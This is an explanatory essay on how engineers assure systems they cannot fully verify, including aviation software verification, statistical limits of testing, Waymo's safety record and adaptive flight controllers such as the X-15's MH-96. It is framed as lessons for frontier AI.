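# How engineers deploy systems they cannot fully verify, and what frontier AI can borrow

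## Why some systems cannot be fully checked before use

Verification means showing, by proof, analysis or testing, that a system meets its stated requirements. Engineers verify aircraft controls, railway signals and reactor protection systems before anyone depends on them, and regulators require this for approval. But engineers cannot fully verify some systems. A self-driving car will meet more situations than its makers can list. An autopilot that retunes itself in flight becomes different from the version that engineers tested. Software that ranks social media posts has no correct answers to test against, and its operator may replace it every few days.

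Engineers have found ways to use some systems they cannot fully check, and developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) now face a version of the same problem, which will probably spread. McDermid, Burton and colleagues (2021) found in *Safer Complex Systems* that some industries had achieved sustained falls in accident rates with existing methods, but that the growing complexity of new systems was outstripping those methods.

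### How engineers verify flight-control software

Flight control is the usual example of verification that works. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) summarises the process for a system such as an autopilot. Engineers first describe the environment: the aeroplane, its aerodynamics, the weather, the sensors and how often they fail. They write requirements for the system's effect on that environment, such as holding altitude within a given range. Then they look for hazards, such as the nose pitching down without a command, and write safety requirements that limit failure rates and ensure that no single fault can cause a catastrophe.

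Engineers next carry out requirements validation, which checks that the safety requirements cover the hazards. They repeat this loop several times because a remedy can introduce a new hazard (a fire-suppression system in the electronics bay can itself fail). Once the loop produces no further changes, they finish specifying how the system will work, build it, and verify that the specification and the program satisfy the safety requirements.

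Verification depends on tracing. DO-178, the software standard for civil aircraft, requires developers to link each requirement to the design, code and tests that implement and check it, and to link each piece of code back to a requirement. NASA recommends tracing in both directions because it reveals missing functions, where a design element has no code, as well as functions nobody asked for, where code has no design element. All of this assumes that the requirements and the program stay fixed, because a passed test is evidence only about the versions it checked.

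*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) reports that no commercial crash on record has been attributed to a failure of software developed and certified under DO-178. Bloomfield and Rushby likewise know of no accident to a modern aircraft caused by a failure of verification, even though the methods are elementary and consist mostly of code review, automated code inspection, and testing, with very little formal proof. They trace the accidents to wrong requirements instead. Before the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, the aircraft's makers had not dealt with the likelihood and hazards of a fault in one sensor, which measures the angle at which the wing meets the air. Verification cannot catch such a mistake because it takes the requirements as given.

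The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, accepts exhaustive testing as a method only for simple systems. For complex ones, according to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), such testing may be impossible because nobody can determine all the states the system could be in, or impractical because it would take too many tests. Manufacturers may then rely on "development assurance", which is planned, systematic work that gives adequate confidence that they have found and corrected the errors in requirements, design and implementation. A limited set of tests is enough because engineers understand how the program works and can infer from the cases they tested how it will behave in others.

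### What defeats the method

A system may operate in an environment where nobody can list every situation it will face. In May 2016 a Tesla Model S running on Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that needs an attentive driver, hit a tractor-trailer crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, and the Tesla's driver died. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) recounts that US accident investigators concluded the system could not identify a truck crossing its path and had not been designed to. They also faulted a design that let the driver stop paying attention to the road for long periods. Dobbe calls the scenario predictable, however, so the engineers could have listed this one in advance.

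The requirements for a fully self-driving car must cover many more situations than those for a car whose driver can take over. Examples include a trailer lying on its side, a police officer waving traffic through a red light, and a child whose costume hides their shape. Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues (2016), in *Verification of Adaptive Systems*, a research report for the FAA, point out that engineers have no known rule for reliably determining when a set of requirements is complete.

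Engineers can limit what a system must handle by restricting its operating domain, the set of conditions (places, weather, speeds, tasks) in which it is approved to run. The car industry calls this the "operational design domain". A car limited to dry city streets below a certain speed does not have to handle snow or motorway merging, but it may still encounter a police officer directing traffic.

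The method also fails when behaviour is learned from data, because the link between requirement and code is missing. A recommender feed is the clearest example. Its developers train a model on records of what people clicked, watched and shared. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts those reactions well, and the feed then ranks posts by predicted reaction. No document states which video a particular user should see next, so a tester has no correct answer to compare the output with.

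Aviation faces the same gap even where the correct output is clear, as it is for a camera system that must recognise a runway. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* explains that in a conventional design, the designer derives each lower-level requirement from the one above and can justify the step. In a neural network, the lowest level consists of thousands of weights used in basic arithmetic, and nobody can match them to the requirements above.

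When a neural network passes a test on one image of a runway, that is weak evidence that it will pass on a slightly different image, because nobody knows what rule the network applied. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) quotes a European study of neural networks in aircraft on how the link from requirement to implementation has become statistical. It also blames outputs that vary from run to run, but that seems to be a smaller problem than not knowing the rule. A trained network with frozen weights can return the same output for the same input every time, and the FAA classes such networks as fixed and deterministic. As of June 2026, the first aviation standard written specifically for AI, ED-324, was still in development, with a target of December 2026.

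Lastly, the system may change after release. An adaptive system is one whose behaviour changes once it is in use, either because it learns in operation or because its developers update it often. (Wilkinson and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for systems that adjust themselves through active feedback.) The self-retuning autopilot is their main subject, and one common design works like this:

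1. A reference model calculates how the aircraft ought to respond to the pilot's command.
2. The controller compares that ideal response with what the aircraft actually did.
3. It adjusts its own gains, the multipliers that set how strongly it reacts to an error, so as to shrink the difference, and then repeats the cycle.

If wing damage makes an aircraft sluggish, an adaptive controller adjusts its gains to compensate, even if no one foresaw that damage. Other controllers also vary their gains with conditions such as airspeed, but they take the values from a table that engineers filled in beforehand, so a test team can check every entry. An adaptive controller can settle on any value in a continuous range, so it has infinitely many possible settings. Wilkinson and colleagues judge it infeasible to show by review, test or conventional analysis that every requirement holds at all of them.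 Testers also struggle to say what the right output would be, because it depends on an internal state that the controller reached through earlier learning and that they cannot observe. In 2016, Wilkinson and colleagues found military and experimental uses of such controllers but none in commercial aircraft.

Updates cause a milder version of this problem. The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in operation, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. Developers can assure each new version of a learned system, but the time this takes limits how often they can update it. A learning system has too many versions to approve one by one, so assurance has to cover the learning process itself, which the FAA still treats as a research topic.

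Many systems combine these difficulties. A self-driving car typically drives on open roads, recognises objects with learned software, and receives updates over the air.

### What counts as harm, and how bad one failure can be

Aviation sorts failures by their worst effect and allows each class a frequency to match. These are the limits in the FAA guidance for large passenger aircraft:

| Class of failure | Effect on people aboard | Average probability allowed per flight hour |
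|---|---|---|
| Minor | Some physical discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 or less |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 or less |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a small number, other than the flight crew | About 1 in 10 million or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion or less, and never from a single failure |

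For cars, the harms are crashes, injuries and deaths, both inside and outside the vehicle. One failure usually kills a few people at most, but a fleet covers enormous distances, so safety engineers need to know the exposure, which is the amount of use in which harm could occur, counted in miles, flight hours, users or sessions. (The FAA uses "exposure time" more narrowly, for the period in which a fault could go unnoticed.) For cars, engineers divide the number of crashes by the miles driven, because the count alone is little help in judging risk.

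One bad recommendation in a feed seldom injures anyone. Recommender systems do harm through repetition, as when a feed shows a distressed teenager the same kind of video every night, and through volume. The European Union's Digital Services Act accordingly requires the largest platforms to assess risks to minors, public health and elections, among other things. If a feed serves a billion sessions a day and does harm in one session out of a million, that is a thousand harmful sessions a day. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that minor risks may become intolerable at vast scale, and they treat how to weigh many small harms against one large accident as a value judgement that society has yet to make.

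These differences determine what risks each field can accept. The operator of a feed can test a doubtful change on some users and then withdraw it, usually with little lasting damage. An aircraft maker cannot accept a crash as a way to learn that a design is faulty. Car companies fall between the two, because the company can survive a single failure that sometimes kills a person in the road.

### "Verified", "assured" and "safe enough"

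Verification is narrower than assurance. It shows that a system meets its requirements, whether or not those were the right ones, so a system can pass verification and still be dangerous, as the 737 MAX was. Assurance is justified confidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use, together with the evidence and argument behind that confidence. A system can earn some degree of assurance without full verification if there is enough other evidence that it is safe.

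Bloomfield and Rushby split assurance into two judgements that people often confuse: how safe the system is, and how confident anyone can be in that estimate. An engineer who is 95% confident that a system's failure rate is below one in a billion per hour expects to be wrong about one such claim in twenty.

"Safe enough" is a decision about residual risk, the risk that remains after all safety measures are in place. (The FAA's guidance uses "residual risk" more narrowly, for the risk that remains once a hidden fault is already present.) No test result can determine how much residual risk is acceptable, so someone has to choose a criterion. Three are in common use.

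One is a fixed target rate, such as aviation's one in a billion per flight hour. According to the FAA, British regulators working on Concorde in the 1960s estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours. They guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of these, so they set a ceiling of one in ten million for all system failures. To avoid adding up every hazard, they later assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share, one in a billion. The target therefore rests on a rough estimate and a convenient round number. The FAA keeps it because the resulting level of safety has been acceptable in service, but does not treat it as an accident-rate goal or as sufficient proof of safety.

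Car engineers more often aim for "no unreasonable risk". ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, defines safety this way and counts a risk as unreasonable if society would find it unacceptable in the context. This definition suits hazards for which nobody has a credible failure rate, but it leaves a great deal to the judgement of whoever approves the release.

The remaining standard is that a system should be better than what it replaces, such as the human driver or last month's version of the feed. This is intuitive, but the result depends on the comparison chosen. The average driver includes drunk and exhausted ones, and Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 refers instead to careful and competent human drivers. Total deaths can also fall even as the system causes new deaths among, say, cyclists. And a new version of a feed may be better than an old one that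 was itself harmful. Even a system that is better on a fair comparison may not satisfy the public. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a judgement that the risk of death people tolerate from autonomous vehicles is one hundredth of what they accept from human drivers.

### What engineers do instead

When full verification is out of reach, engineers turn to the following substitutes, roughly in this order:

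1. They calculate how much testing a claimed failure rate would need, and so what testing can show before release.
2. They freeze the part that adapts, confine it behind a simpler part that they can verify, or agree with the regulator in advance which changes they may make.
3. They write a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, and use it to decide whether a particular version may go out.
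4. They release that version to a few users, vehicles or places and compare the results with those of the old one before going wider.
5. They monitor the system in use, and restrict it or go back to the previous version when it fails.
6. They report accidents, and near misses that could have caused harm but did not, so that they and others can correct the fault.

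## Calculate what testing could prove

Before testing starts, engineers can calculate how much failure-free use they would need to support the failure rate they hope to claim. For rare and severe harms, this usually requires more testing than anyone can do before release, so much of the safety argument has to come from other evidence.

### How far a clean record limits the failure rate

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of r failures per unit of exposure, and that one failure does not make another more likely. The chance that it gets through n units without failing is e^(−rn). A high rate makes a clean record unlikely, so engineers look for the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

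e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = −ln(0.05) ≈ 3, so r ≈ 3/n

After n units of testing with no failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. A thousand failure-free hours support a claim of at most 3 failures per thousand hours. To claim a rate of at most r, engineers need about 3/r units without a failure. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. If failures occur, the test must run longer to support the same claim. At 95% confidence, one failure raises the 3 to about 4.7, and three failures raise it to about 7.8.

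The 95% confidence level means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, fewer than one such test in twenty would end without a failure. It is not the probability that the system meets its target, which also depends on what engineers had reason to believe before the test.

The units can be miles, flight hours or prompts to an AI model. The rule holds only if the test resembles later use (miles driven in Phoenix are no evidence of how a car handles snow), the system stays the same throughout, and testers notice every failure.

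### A billion hours

Demonstrating that an aircraft meets aviation's limit for catastrophic failures, one in a billion per flight hour, would take about 3 billion failure-free hours. Flying nonstop, one aircraft would need about 340,000 years to log those hours, and a fleet of 10,000 would need about 34 years.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, uses a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for 10 billion hours on average before failing. Testers would expect to wait 1,141,550 years for the first failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Even then, one failure would be too few for a reliable estimate.

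Butler and Finelli also examined two possible shortcuts. One was to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate from the improvement, using a reliability growth model. They fitted such a model to a program from an earlier experiment, in which six rounds of fixes had cut the program's chance of failing on each input from 98% to under 0.1%. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and they would wait about 340,000 years for the last one to appear.

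The other shortcut was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and choose the output by vote. If the versions failed independently, three ordinary programs would make one extremely reliable system. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. For very reliable systems, testing cannot show whether failures are independent either. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours, joint failures are about a thousand times more frequent than they would be under independence, yet a century of testing would probably reveal none.

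### Even odds from a perfect record

*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) instead calculates how likely a system is to keep working, which is what matters most to users. It assumes an observer who knows nothing about the system beforehand and treats every failure rate as equally likely. If this observer sees t₀ hours of use without a failure, the chance of a further t hours without one is t₀/(t₀ + t).

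When t equals t₀, the chance is one half. A system that has run for a thousand hours without failure therefore has only even odds of running for another thousand, and even odds of a billion more would require a billion already completed. The chance of surviving a further tenth of the time already observed is 91%, and the chance of surviving ten times as long is 9%. A clean record is therefore good evidence that a system will keep working in the near future, but poor evidence that a fleet will get through its lifetime without a failure.

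Littlewood and Strigini concluded that anyone who claims very high reliability must have had strong grounds for it before testing. An engineer who tests a system for a thousand hours and then claims it has an even chance of lasting a million must have more or less believed that before the test. A good development process can justify only a little of this belief. If a company's method has succeeded ten times out of ten, an observer who knew nothing about it beforehand should still put the chance that it fails next time at one in twelve.

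Fixing bugs also improves reliability less and less as testing continues. In one command-and-control system, total testing time was 22 times the program's estimated average time between failures at the 40th failure, and 70 times at the 130th. Frequent faults show up early, so the remaining ones are rarer, and a fix can introduce a worse fault than the one it removes.

Regulators have responded in two ways. Civil aviation sets no numerical failure rate for software, because the committee behind DO-178 found that no available method gave figures it could trust. Manufacturers rely on development assurance instead. Draft guidance from Britain's nuclear regulator told assessors never to assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, so plants also had to have separate protection. By the 3/n rule, a claim at that limit needs about 30,000 failure-free demands,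 which testers can run.

### How many miles for a self-driving car

The best-known calculation for cars is in Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, published in 2016 by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. Their benchmark was the 2013 record of American drivers, which was 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. They counted all motor vehicles on all roads because they were considering cars that could drive anywhere. To turn miles into years, they imagined 100 test cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

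They asked how far the cars would have to drive to support each of three claims with 95% confidence:

| Harm | The rate is no higher than the human rate, if the cars have no failures at all | The estimated rate is within 20% of the true rate, if that equals the human rate | The rate is lower than the human rate, if it is really 20% lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 8.8 billion miles (400 years) | 11 billion miles (500 years) |
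| Reported injuries | 3.9 million miles (2 months) | 125 million miles (5.7 years) | 161 million miles (7.3 years) |
| Reported crashes | 1.6 million miles (1 month) | 51 million miles (2.3 years) | 65 million miles (3 years) |

The 275 million miles again come from the 3/n rule, as 3 divided by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The second claim needs far more driving because estimating the rate that precisely requires data on about 96 deaths.

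For the third claim, the 11-billion-mile test would have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Kalra and Paddock also give a figure of 5 billion miles, but a test of that length would miss the improvement half the time. Smaller improvements take more miles to detect, so if the cars were 5% safer than people instead of 20%, the test would take 215 billion miles.

Even these figures are low, because they treat the human rate as known and fixed. People fail to report many injuries and crashes, and the US death rate had fallen since 1994, when it was 1.73 per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety, measured by deaths and injuries, through test driving alone before release.

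### What 271 million driverless miles show

Ten years later, Waymo has nearly reached the smallest of RAND's mileage figures for deaths. The company, which runs driverless taxis in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. At the RAND rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over that distance.

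Waymo publishes no separate count of deaths, because its cars have not driven far enough for a statistical comparison. It groups deaths with serious injuries, and its figures imply about three crashes in that combined category, so at most about three of the crashes it counted were fatal. The count leaves out crashes for which Waymo could not obtain a police report and crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car. The 95% upper bound is about 1.1 fatal crashes per 100 million miles if none of the three was fatal, which is roughly the human death rate, and about 2.9 if all three were. The record is therefore compatible with a death rate far below the human one and, if all three crashes were fatal, with one well above it.

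The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% below the human benchmark of 3.77. It had about 180 such crashes where human drivers would have had more than 1,000. That is enough crashes to estimate the rate to within about 15% by Kalra and Paddock's formula, so chance cannot explain a gap this large. For crashes with a serious injury or death, Waymo's rate is 0.01 per million miles and the human benchmark is 0.21. The advantage varies by type of crash, with injury crashes down 96% at intersections but only 48% for rear-end collisions.

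The result depends on the benchmark, which the company builds like this:

1. It takes police-reported crashes and total mileage for passenger vehicles in the areas where it operates, leaving out freeways.
2. It counts crashed vehicles, not crashes. An average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so dividing crashes by everyone's mileage would make human drivers look almost twice as safe.
3. It raises the human injury figure to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that, by a federal estimate, nobody reports to the police.
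4. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since crash rates differ between neighbourhoods.

The correction for unreported crashes favours Waymo, but the conclusion does not depend on it. Without it, the human rate would be roughly 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be about 74% lower. The airbag comparison uses no such correction and also shows an 82% reduction. The choice of area matters more, since the human benchmark is 6.71 in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

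The benchmark still does not adjust for time of day, although human crash rates rise late at night. It also includes drunk drivers and old cars, so it shows how Waymo compares with existing traffic rather than with a sober driver in a new car. A study of insurance claims over 25 million miles partly addressed this by comparing Waymo's cars with human-driven cars of recent model years, and found 90% fewer bodily injury claims for Waymo. The benchmark comparison covers only surface streets, so it provides no evidence about freeways.

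The data and analysis are Waymo's own. The crash counts come from reports it must file with the federal road safety regulator. Waymo also publishes its data and methods, so outside assessors can repeat the calculation, but they rely on the company for the mileage.

### Why pooled miles mislead when the software changes

Waymo drove nearly all of those miles with software it has since replaced. It pools data from different releases because splitting the data would leave too few crashes in each part. This is reasonable for estimating the service's effect so far, but future passengers will ride with the newest version.

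Suppose the last 10 million of the 271.3 million miles came from a new release with twice the injury rate of the old ones. It would have about 13 injury crashes instead of the usual 7, but the pooled rate would rise only from 0.67 to about 0.69 per million miles. Deaths are even harder to assess, because 10 million miles without one support an upper bound of 30 deaths per 100 million miles, more than 27 times the human rate. A company that updates its software every few weeks may never drive far enough with one version to learn anything useful about its death rate.

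A new software version may not be more reliable than the last, so *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that each version needs some road testing of its own. This weakens the argument that the old record understates the software's safety because the software keeps improving. Developers have a better argument if they can show that the part of the car that prevents serious accidents has not changed. Waymo assesses each release separately and does not rely on the pooled record to approve new software.

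### Adding what engineers already know

Bayesian methods include what engineers learned before the test, which the 3/n rule leaves out. An assessor states how probable each failure rate seemed beforehand (the "prior") and updates those probabilities with the test results. But nobody can justify a probability for every possible rate, and when there are few or no failures, an arbitrary choice of prior can determine the answer.

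Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this problem. The assessor commits only to a statement that the evidence can support, such as "I am 90% confident that the car meets its design target". A theorem then identifies the prior that gives the most pessimistic result among all those consistent with the statement.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako et al., 2020) applies the method to the RAND question. In its example, a company designs its cars to be 100 times safer than human drivers and is 90% confident that it succeeded. The most pessimistic prior puts the remaining 10% on cars only just worse than human drivers, since these are the hardest to detect by testing. The odds that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers then start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1 for 95% confidence. Roughly doubling the odds in this way takes 69 million miles without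 a death, instead of 275 million. If the company starts with 10% confidence, the odds must improve 171-fold, and the requirement rises to 476 million miles.

The saving in test miles comes entirely from the prior, so the prior needs its own evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this evidence could come from a separate safety system that can bring the car to a safe stop and is simple enough to verify by conventional means. They also show that a single death can eliminate the saving. Suppose one person dies and the company wants to claim a rate of 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles. An assessor who treats every rate as equally likely beforehand would need 1.15 billion miles in total. The conservative method, starting from 90% confidence, requires 3.88 billion, because it has to allow for the possibility that the 90% referred to a nearly perfect car, which a single death makes very unlikely.

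The same method can carry some evidence over from one version to the next. In the example of Zhao and colleagues, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, and the company wants to make the same claim for the new one:

| Confidence that the new version is no worse than the old | Further miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

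The last figure is larger than the 69 million that the old version originally needed. The old version began with direct evidence that it met its target, whereas the company knows only that the new one is probably no worse. A developer who wants to reuse miles from an old version therefore needs very good evidence that the update did no harm.

Assessors can also be less conservative than they think. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a monitor that either lets a self-driving car proceed or intervenes. The monitor can fail by braking for no reason or by missing a real danger, and some logs record only that it failed, not how. They found that an assessor who uses such logs cautiously may still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. Recording the type of failure takes work because, once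 the monitor has braked, engineers can't observe what would have happened otherwise and have to reconstruct it, usually by simulation.

### Building confidence from safe operation

If no feasible test can establish a lifetime failure rate, a developer can make a smaller claim, such as a 95% chance of no accident in the next six months. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) turns this into a method for expanding a fleet. The developer starts with a few vehicles, and their safe operation justifies a limited amount of further use. If that use is also safe, it justifies more. The paper calls the amount of future use that the record supports the "confidence horizon".

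The calculation needs one input from before the launch, the probability that the system has no dangerous design fault at all. The method then assumes the worst about the remaining probability. A fault that causes frequent accidents would already have appeared, and a very rare one is unlikely to matter soon, so the worst case is a fault somewhere in between. For 95% confidence of no accident, Bishop and colleagues obtain these horizons:

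| Probability, before launch, of no dangerous fault | Confidence horizon, as a multiple of past accident-free use |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 |
| 82% | 1 |
| 90% | 3 |
| 92% | 5 |

Littlewood and Strigini showed that if an observer knows only that a system has run for some time without failing, the odds are even that it will run for that long again without failing. If the observer was 82% confident beforehand that the system had no faults, the chance is at least 95%.

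A growing fleet has a shorter horizon, because more vehicles are operating at once. With a multiple of 5 and a fixed fleet, one accident-free year supports five more. If the fleet has grown steadily from nothing and keeps growing at the same pace, one year supports less than a year and a half. In one example, a company runs five vehicles for two years and then adds ten a month, which cuts the horizon to 10 months. If it adds only three a month for the first year of production, the horizon never falls below 15.4 months. A company can therefore choose a growth rate that keeps the risk within its chosen limit.

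Bishop and colleagues think the method best suits small fleets in controlled places, such as heavy trucks in a mine. They doubt that anyone will have good grounds for believing that a car for general use on public roads has no dangerous faults. For such cars, they replace that belief with the belief that the accident rate is very low, but their simple calculation then holds only for an early period with a few test vehicles.

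Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in the safety of self-driving cars, objects that schemes of this kind put the public at risk while the evidence accumulates. If the initial belief is wrong, an accident reveals the mistake. He thinks it is unsafe to run cars without a human driver to find out whether they are safe, and that expanding in phases does not solve the problem.

The method's figures partly support him. A 95% chance of no accident still leaves up to a one-in-twenty chance of an accident, and the pedestrians and other drivers who share that risk have not agreed to it. Bishop and colleagues can answer that their method at least calculates and limits the risk, while companies that expand by intuition do neither. That is a good reason to use the method to decide how fast a fleet should grow.

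But it cannot justify the first driverless mile. The horizon is a multiple of past use, and there is no past use before launch, so the decision to begin rests entirely on prior confidence. Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that such confidence can be very wrong. They cite the first version of the control system for the Ariane 5 rocket, which was carefully developed but certain to destroy the rocket. Koopman's objection is therefore strongest against developers whose confidence comes mainly from driving, and weaker against those who have verified something, such as a simple backup that stops the car when the learned software goes wrong.

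## Freeze, confine or pre-approve the part that adapts

Engineers cannot rely on old test results once a system has adjusted itself, so they restrict the adjustment. Flight control has the longest record of what can go wrong without these restrictions.

### How an adaptive autopilot sets its own gain

An autopilot corrects errors by moving the control surfaces, and its gain determines how far it moves them for a given error. With a gain of 0.2, it moves the tail by 1 degree to correct an error of 5 degrees per second in the pitch rate. No single gain suits a very fast aircraft at every altitude. A small movement of the tail has a large effect in dense air and almost none in thin air, so a high gain makes the aircraft overcorrect and oscillate at low altitude, while a low gain leaves it sluggish at high altitude.

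The X-15, a rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force flew from 1959 to 1968, flew through both extremes within minutes. One of the three aircraft carried an adaptive controller, the MH-96, which NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes. Like other adaptive autopilots, it compared the aircraft's response with that of a reference model, which in pitch took half a second to reach 63% of the rate the pilot commanded. It multiplied the difference by the gain and moved the tail accordingly. A "gain changer" monitored the control signal for small, rapid oscillations, which are the first sign of too much gain. It raised the gain when the oscillations were weak and lowered it when they passed a preset level.

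Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, express the gain changer's rule as a formula:

y = |filtered control signal| − k

The filter keeps only the frequencies at which instability would appear, and k is the largest oscillation the designers accept. The gain falls when y is positive and rises when y is negative. The designers intended to keep the gain just below the point where the aircraft would become unstable.

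This worked well for most of 65 flights. The designers did not need accurate data on the aircraft's aerodynamics, and the controller compensated when engineers added pods to the wingtips or fitted a distorted tail panel. NASA judged it better than the fixed-gain controllers on the other two X-15s for flights out of the atmosphere, because it damped oscillations earlier on the way back down.

Many newer controllers adjust their gains in response to the tracking error, which is the gap between the reference model and the aircraft. When the aircraft is flying well, this error is close to zero and the controller has little to learn from except sensor noise. Jacklin (2008), in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, gives two remedies. Engineers can add small deliberate disturbances, though this makes control somewhat worse, or switch learning off while the error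 is small. Nguyen (2018), in *Verification and Validation Challenges for Adaptive Flight Control of Complex Autonomous Systems*, adds that under a steady disturbance the learned values can drift without limit even though the control signal stays within bounds, so an observer watching only that signal might not notice the drift.

### The X-15 crash of 1967

On 15 November 1967 Major Michael Adams piloted the adaptive X-15 on its 65th flight. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, gives the times below, and NASA's biography *Michael J. Adams* gives most of the heights.

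| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:30:07 | The X-15 dropped from a B-52 bomber at 45,000 feet and climbed under rocket power. |
| 10:31:07 | At about 90,000 feet, arcing in the motor of a wingtip experiment disturbed the aircraft's electrical system. The disturbance lasted nearly three minutes. |
| 10:31:28 | Adams reported that the computer and instrument malfunction lights were on. |
| 10:31:40 | He rocked the wings for an experiment, much further than planned, and the nose began to drift to the right. |
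| About 10:33 | The aircraft reached its peak of 266,000 feet, pointing 15 degrees off course. |
| 10:33:05 | Adams switched to a second stick, which controlled the small steering rockets directly, but left the adaptive controller on. |
| 10:33:25 | Ground control, which had no display of the aircraft's heading, told him he was in "real good shape". |
| 10:34:01 | Adams reported a spin. The aircraft was travelling at five times the speed of sound. |
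| 10:34:30 | The aircraft came out of the spin, upside down and diving at about 45 degrees. It was at about 118,000 feet. |
| 10:34:37 | The adaptive controller began to drive the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum speed, 26 degrees per second. |
| 10:34:54 | The aircraft began to break up near 65,000 feet, under forces of more than 15 g. Adams died. |

According to NASA, Adams had a good chance of rolling upright and landing after the spin. The adaptive controller prevented this because its gain changer failed to reduce the gain as needed when the aircraft fell into denser air.

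NASA had seen the underlying fault on two earlier flights, when the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll. When the controller commanded the tail surfaces to move faster than they could, they lagged behind, which made the aircraft less stable. Large, slow signals also saturated the electronics and masked the rapid oscillation the gain changer was supposed to detect, so it raised the gain when it should have lowered it. The oscillation grew until the surfaces were moving at their top speed, and then it sustained itself. Because the X-15 used the same tail surfaces for pitch and roll, saturation in one could leave no control in the other.

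Investigators disagreed about how Adams entered a spin. The accident board blamed distraction, a misread instrument and possibly vertigo, and concluded that the adaptive controller then caused the aircraft to break up. Barshi and colleagues put more weight on the electrical fault and on ground control, which kept reassuring Adams despite clear signs of malfunction. They found no evidence that disorientation impaired him during the boost phase or the experimental manoeuvres. Managers had not required environmental tests of the wingtip experiment because they did not class it as critical to flight.

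Dydek and colleagues offer another explanation. In their simulation, one control surface lost 80% of its effectiveness 80 seconds into the flight, and the aircraft then drifted about 15 degrees off heading, dived and spun much as the real one had. A modern adaptive controller recovered from the same failure. The simulation shows that one assumed fault could have caused a similar crash and that the new controller could handle that fault. This is too little to support their conclusion that every X-15 flight would have ended safely with such a controller. The simulation also did not reproduce the real aircraft's excessive wing-rocking or its recovery from the spin.

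The accounts agree that the MH-96 had a known tendency to oscillate near maximum gain and that no independent device switched it off when that happened. The safeguard was a procedure that required the pilot to disengage it when he changed sticks. Adams, under a very heavy workload, apparently forgot. Barshi and colleagues think that disengaging it would probably have prevented the oscillation. According to *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014), this was, as of 2014, the only aerospace flight accident to have killed crew on a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

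### Neural networks on a modified F-15

*Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* (Bomben, Smolka and colleagues) describes NASA flights in 2006 in which neural networks adjusted the control gains of a modified F-15 fighter. The aim was to keep a damaged aircraft flyable. The flight computers simulated damage by freezing one side of the horizontal tail or altering the signals to the canards, small forward wings that kept the aircraft stable. The networks received no information about the failure and reacted only to the difference between the aircraft's response and that of the reference model.

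Two pilots flew in formation with another aircraft and tracked a target through a 3 g turn, rating the handling on a standard scale from 1 (excellent) to 10 (uncontrollable). The first pilot's rating for bringing the gunsight onto the target improved from 5 to 3 when the networks were on and the tail was frozen in its neutral position. The second pilot's rating for the same task in pitch worsened from 2 to 5 when the networks were on and the tail was frozen 2 degrees away from neutral. During formation flight, the second pilot also found that aggressive corrections in pitch set off a sideways oscillation. The networks took time to learn, and the first pilot noticed a marked improvement only after about 30 seconds.

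Two pilots' ratings are weak evidence about how often adaptation helps, but they show that a controller can work as designed and still make one kind of motion worse while improving another.

The networks ran on a single computer with no redundancy, and the engineers treated the networks' software as experimental, so they placed a limiter between the networks and the flight controls. The limiter had fixed outer boundaries, and any command beyond them disengaged the system at once. The limiter also had a narrower window inside them that could move slowly. The networks could change their commands quickly within this window, but if a command reached the edge, the limiter slowed it and eventually disengaged the system. This allowed the large, gradual adjustments that a damaged aircraft needs while stopping sudden, extreme commands.

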